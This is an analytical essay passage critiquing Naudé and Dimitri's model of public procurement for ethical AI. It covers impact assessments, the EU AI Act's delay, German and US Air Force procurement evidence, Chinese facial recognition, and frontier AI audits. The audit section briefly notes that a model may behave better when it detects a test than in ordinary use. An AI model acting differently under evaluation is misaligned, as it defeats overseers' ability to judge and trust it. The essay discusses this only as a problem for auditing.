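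Keeping the model simple does not justify some of its problems, however. Making success depend on C alone leaves the model just as simple, and letting an unfunded company go ahead by itself adds only one term. These modelling choices matter because the 2024 book by Naudé and colleagues still describes the model as the source of the chapter's "crucial insight".

Naudé and Dimitri also assume that each additional euro of research achieves no more than the last. They acknowledge that this is false for several technologies, where early spending achieves little until a project reaches a certain size, but they see no major loss of generality. However, the assumption can greatly change the result. If the first €10 million of research on the X-ray system did not raise its chance of success, the pull payment needed to start the project would rise from just over €5 million to about €39 million.

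### Paying for impact assessments or requiring them

Naudé and Dimitri use the model to argue against compulsory technology impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of a technology before investing in it. They think a legal requirement would be particularly harmful to innovation, and suggest that digital technology has kept advancing partly because developers did not need permission. They argue that procurement could "obtain the same results" by rewarding companies that carry out assessments and perhaps sharing the cost.

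The EU has relied more on requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the AI Act regulates systems by their risk and will take full effect in 2028. That is later than planned because the EU amended the law in 2026. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that the amendment moved the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the law too demanding and the changes mostly cosmetic, and concludes that the EU has only bought time. The delay shows that legislators worry about the burden, as Naudé and Dimitri do, but it is not evidence that the requirements reduce innovation.

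In Naudé and Dimitri's baseline model, a fixed compliance cost does not change how much a company invests if it goes ahead, so it stops only companies whose expected profit is smaller than the cost. Song's article gives an estimate of €29,300 per system per year for complying with the AI Act. In the X-ray example, one year of this cost would stop companies with a private revenue between €25 million and about €26.4 million, but a company expecting €30 million would still go ahead. Several years of compliance, or a cost that grew with the size of the project, would stop more companies.

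A reward avoids this harm because no company has to apply for it, but for the same reason it cannot fully replace a requirement. In the repaired model, the company with a €1 billion market has a 36 percent chance of not getting funding. It would then sell its system anyway and spend nothing on ethics, whereas a legal requirement would still apply to it.

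## What public buyers must specify and verify, and whether procurement changes what firms build

The 2021 model reduces ethics to a single number that the authority can see. A real authority has to write its ethical requirements into a contract and then check whether the system it receives meets them. Naudé and Dimitri say an authority that uses pre-commercial procurement for this should encourage cooperation, insist on ethical design methods, promote openness, make sure companies have enough data, and keep records for audits.

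### The five demands

Naudé and Dimitri want companies to cooperate with each other and with research organizations, and they want several disciplines involved. They take their methods from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who suggested making the shared gains from cooperation large and penalizing companies that refuse. Cooperation fits poorly with a procedure that eliminates companies after each phase, because a company that shared a better way of finding small tumors could help a rival take its place in the next phase. The hospital authority would probably get more cooperation on work that gives no company an advantage, such as building a common set of test X-rays.

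The demand for ethical design applies to every phase. Naudé and Dimitri draw on Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who described two approaches in 2016. Developers can follow a framework such as value-sensitive design, which makes them consider the values of the people affected from the start. They can also study the social and political history of their data. For example, if some districts had few X-ray machines, the hospital's archive will contain few X-rays of their residents, and a system trained on it may work badly for them. But a company can follow either approach and still produce an unfair system, so the authority also needs to test the result.

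Naudé and Dimitri use "openness" to mean that outsiders should be able to examine the purchased system and help evaluate it. They draw on Nick Bostrom, who thought openness would speed up AI's development and spread in the medium term but might eventually discourage innovation, because companies invest partly in the hope of a monopoly. Naudé and Dimitri reply that the government can make up for this by sharing costs and risks. Their model shows that this could be expensive. If openness let rivals copy the X-ray system and cut its private revenue from €20 million to €10 million, the smallest pull payment that could start the project would rise from just over €5 million to just over €15 million.

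The fourth demand is for "data-rich" contracts, which give companies access to the large datasets that AI needs. A few big firms hold most of this data, so a hospital that opened its archive would help smaller companies compete. But it would also give them records that its own contract requires companies to keep private. Sharing the archive would not necessarily make the system fairer either, because an archive with few patients from one district has the same gap however many companies use it.

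Documentation is the easiest demand to put in a contract. The authority would keep a record of how the company built and tested the system, including any impact assessments. Naudé and Dimitri want this record so that the authority can investigate problems later and catch any drift in a system that keeps learning.

### Whether the authority can measure ethics

At the end of the last phase, the authority has to decide whether the prototype meets the requirements in the call. Naudé and Dimitri take their standard from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who holds that a system embodies a value, such as human health, if its developers designed it for that value and if using it promotes it. The hospital can look in the company's records for evidence that the system was designed for the value, but it can only learn about the effects by watching the system at work.

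Naudé and Dimitri recommend outside audits, red teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses), rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about accidents. They want monitoring to continue after delivery because a system can have unexpected effects and people's values change. They expect some accidents whatever the authority does, so they also want governments to make sure that insurance covers AI.

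All this requires expertise inside government. Naudé and Dimitri mention software for analyzing ethical dilemmas and the Moral Machine, a project that collects the public's moral preferences. A radiology department would get more use from a good statistician. If a hospital's test set includes 40 cancer patients from a minority group and the system misses four of them, its estimated miss rate for that group is 10 percent, but the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 24 percent. The hospital could not tell from this whether the system works as well for that group as for everyone else.

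Even perfect measurements would not produce the number *e* in the 2021 model, because the authority would still have to decide how much extra fairness makes up for weaker privacy. Naudé and Dimitri do not suggest a way to do that. In the repaired version of the model, the company would put its whole ethics budget into things the authority can see, because nothing else would improve its chance of being funded. If the authority can read documents but cannot measure error rates reliably, the company would spend the budget on documents instead of on reducing errors.

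The authority would face a harder task if the supplier built its product on one of the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of the companies that develop such models, with access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, with auditors seeing more confidential information and relying less on what companies tell them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out deception by the company about anything important. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for technical and organizational reasons.

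They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it, so they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Such quick changes are a problem for a contract that pays according to the ethical level at delivery. A model may also behave better when it detects a test than in ordinary use, so the hospital would need evidence from real use as well as from the prototype phase.

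### Naudé and Dimitri's three cases

Naudé and Dimitri describe three projects as examples of pre-commercial procurement of AI. One was THALEA, an EU-funded project that five hospitals in different European countries ran in 2015 and 2016 to develop a telemedicine system for intensive care units. A Dutch participant, NewCompliance, developed its system for operating rooms, attracted venture capital, and sold the system to hospitals in the EU and the United States.

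A group of Danish hospitals began the second project in 2014 with money from the Danish Market Development Fund. They wanted self-driving robots that could disinfect hospitals with ultraviolet light. Blue Ocean Robotics completed the work in 2017, three years before hospitals around the world needed such robots for the COVID-19 pandemic. The company later raised millions of dollars.

The Dutch province of North Brabant wanted to prevent the traffic jams that form when one driver brakes suddenly and the drivers behind brake harder. Between 2014 and 2016, Be-Mobile developed an application that combines live traffic data with vehicle speeds and tells drivers which road or lane to take. The company then raised money and expanded.

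These cases show that pre-commercial procurement can lead to products that sell. Naudé and Dimitri do not mention any ethical requirement in the three calls, or any way public funding made the products safer or fairer. The traffic application would have been a good test because it uses data about people's movements, but they do not say how it protected drivers' privacy. They also picked successful projects and did not compare the companies with similar ones that received no contract. They recommend more research on the lessons of such projects.

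### Whether procurement makes firms more innovative

Naudé and Dimitri draw their statistical evidence mainly from Germany, which changed its procurement law in 2009 so that public bodies could ask for innovation when choosing a supplier. Before the change, a town might have asked for 280 street lights with 70-watt sodium lamps. Afterward, it could ask for a certain level of light on 18 streets and 85 percent lower energy use than the existing system, and let the bidders choose the technology.

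Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2020), in *Public Procurement of Innovation*, studied whether contracts that call for innovation affect firms' sales of new products and services. They used responses from 3,410 German firms to an official innovation survey covering 2010 to 2012. An earlier version, *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation* (2018), gives the details. Firms with such contracts earned a larger share of their turnover from new products and services. The difference was 8.7 percentage points in the basic estimate and similar with other methods. For 2012, this came to €13 billion of extra turnover from new products, or 0.37 percent of German GDP.

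Naudé and Dimitri report the €13 billion gain without mentioning that most of it came from products that were new to the firm but already existed elsewhere. Czarnitzki and colleagues found no significant effect on products new to the market. They had expected this because procurement officials often lack the technical knowledge to judge untested technology, and because an official who backs a failure may bear the consequences personally, while many others share the benefits of a success.

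This is less of a problem for human-centered AI than it might seem, because incremental improvements, such as adding clear explanations to an existing diagnostic system, would still be useful. But it is a problem for Naudé and Dimitri's choice of instrument, since pre-commercial procurement is meant for needs that no existing product can meet. Czarnitzki and colleagues exclude pre-commercial procurement because they treat it as a form of contract research, so their estimates don't show how well it works.

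Other German evidence suggests that ordinary procurement can make firms less innovative. In *Public Procurement Can Hinder Innovation*, Krieger, Pruefer and Strecke (2024) studied firms that won tenders awarded solely on lowest price. Winning such a tender reduced a firm's turnover from new or improved products by 10.6 percent and raised its turnover from established ones by 3.2 percent. These tenders made up 57 percent of all tenders in the European Economic Area between 2012 and 2019, and 63 percent of those won by firms in Germany.

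The same economists revised the analysis in *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms' Innovation Performance Heterogeneity* (2026), using data on 4,675 firms. Price-only tenders were now associated with 11.7 percent lower turnover from new products. Tenders with other criteria did better, but innovation rose with the number of criteria only up to a point and then fell. Between 19 and 27 percent of the firms that won such tenders were past that point, depending on the measure of innovation. Krieger and colleagues suggest that long lists of criteria make bidding costly and lead firms to focus on satisfying formal requirements instead of developing better products.

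The gain from adding criteria also looks small. Judging by Krieger and colleagues' rounded coefficients, the best list was about six words long, and with a list of that length a winner's turnover from new products was roughly what it would have been without any public contract. An authority that listed safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy would already have used five words. The comparison is crude, because the study counted only the criteria for choosing a winner, not the requirements in the technical specification, where an authority could put minimum ethical standards. Krieger and colleagues also say they cannot show that the criteria caused the differences.

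Arrieta Vidal and Zavala (2026), in *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, found a similar pattern among German firms. Those with more exposure to public procurement were slightly less likely to introduce products new to the market and earned slightly more from existing ones. The researchers suggest that contracts may reward firms for meeting a specification rather than for doing something new.

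### How much the buyer should specify

The US Air Force provides better evidence on how to write a call for proposals. From 2018, in a research program for small businesses, it ran conventional competitions, in which it specified the product it wanted, alongside open ones, in which firms proposed their own ideas. In the 2022 version of *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues measured the effects by comparing firms that had narrowly won each competition with firms that had narrowly lost it. The two groups should have been similar in other respects.

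In the published version of *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's use of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology but tended to lock firms into the program. Open awards may do better partly because open competitions attract different firms, but the 2024 version reports evidence that openness also has an effect of its own. In the 2021 version, even conventional awards had a positive effect on innovation when the topic was less specific.

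For the hospital authority, this is a reason to specify the result it wants and leave the method to the companies. It could require the system to miss no more cancers in one group of patients than in another. Naudé and Dimitri would instead prescribe part of the method, by demanding that companies follow particular ethical design frameworks. However, the Air Force study measured innovation and adoption, and firms that are free to propose anything may not propose something more ethical. An authority that wants human-centered AI must at least include that requirement in its specification.

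Naudé and Dimitri also mention a historical study that comes closer to their question. Jeffrey Clemens and Parker Rogers examined patents for artificial limbs during the US Civil War and the First World War and found that the way the government bought the limbs strongly influenced whether inventors worked on cost or quality. Naudé and Dimitri find this encouraging because they regard human-centered AI as mainly a matter of quality. The study does suggest that contract terms can change which features inventors improve. But users can judge the quality of an artificial limb more easily than patients can judge the fairness of an AI system.

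### Chinese facial recognition

The best evidence that governments can steer AI comes from China, where police forces buy facial recognition software to monitor the public. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and 28,023 public security contracts involving at least one of them. A firm working for the police often gains access to surveillance video, which it can use to train its software.

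To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues compared contracts from places with many surveillance cameras per person (data-rich contracts) to contracts from places with few (data-poor contracts). They followed each firm's software releases before and after its first police contract. Firms with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-poor ones. They also released more software for government use, so the commercial work did not displace the government work. The two groups' output had not differed before the contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the gap.

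Naudé and Dimitri cite an earlier version of Beraja and colleagues' research to support their call for data-rich contracts. The research supports the claim that access to public data helps AI companies develop products. But Beraja and colleagues counted software products without assessing whether they were fair or respected privacy. In a 2021 version of the paper, they warned that surveillance states' demand for AI may distort innovation and infringe civil liberties. They thought that giving firms government data might be justified when the data was useful for many purposes and citizens had few concerns about privacy. Medical records seem unlikely to meet the second condition.

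*AI-tocracy*, a later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after political unrest, and that the technology helped suppress unrest. Good weather normally brings out more protesters, but the weather had less effect on unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. Two years after receiving a first contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

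Together, these studies support the claim that public purchasing can influence what AI companies build, including what they sell to private customers. They also undermine the idea that the state's mission will lead public buyers to ask for ethical AI, since the Chinese police got the technology they wanted and the same contracts helped spread it abroad.

### Governments and the largest AI developers

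Democratic governments can also want fewer ethical limits than their suppliers do. In 2026, the US Department of Defense clashed with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. This reversed the roles in Naudé and Dimitri's model, since the company set the ethical conditions and the buyer tried to remove them.

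Even a government that put ethics first would have limited financial influence over the largest developers. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Naudé and Dimitri cite a figure of more than $2 billion for AI Next, a major program of the US defense research agency DARPA. At their July rate, the two companies would take in that much in about a week. Payments that small would change little, as in the X-ray example with a large market.

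A public buyer may have more influence if it offers something firms cannot easily buy, such as data. The Chinese firms benefited from data they could not have collected themselves, and a national health service has data of similar value. It could make access conditional on safety and fairness requirements, though it would first have to settle the privacy problem. Smaller companies that make specialized medical or administrative systems would also have more reason to accept conditions, because a public contract could be a large part of their income.

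Brundage and colleagues suggest using procurement to spread independent audits of frontier AI. Governments would require these audits in their contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense, and would also require suppliers to have explicit insurance against AI risks. Because the audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, one contract could affect much more than the product the government buys. An audit also gives the buyer better evidence than a company's own description of its ethics.

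Procurement is only one of the eight steps that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Others include accrediting auditors, creating a body to oversee them, and paying for research to make the higher levels of assurance possible. Without enough competent auditors, an audit requirement in a contract could become a formality. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in private revenue could also turn down the contract to avoid the audit.
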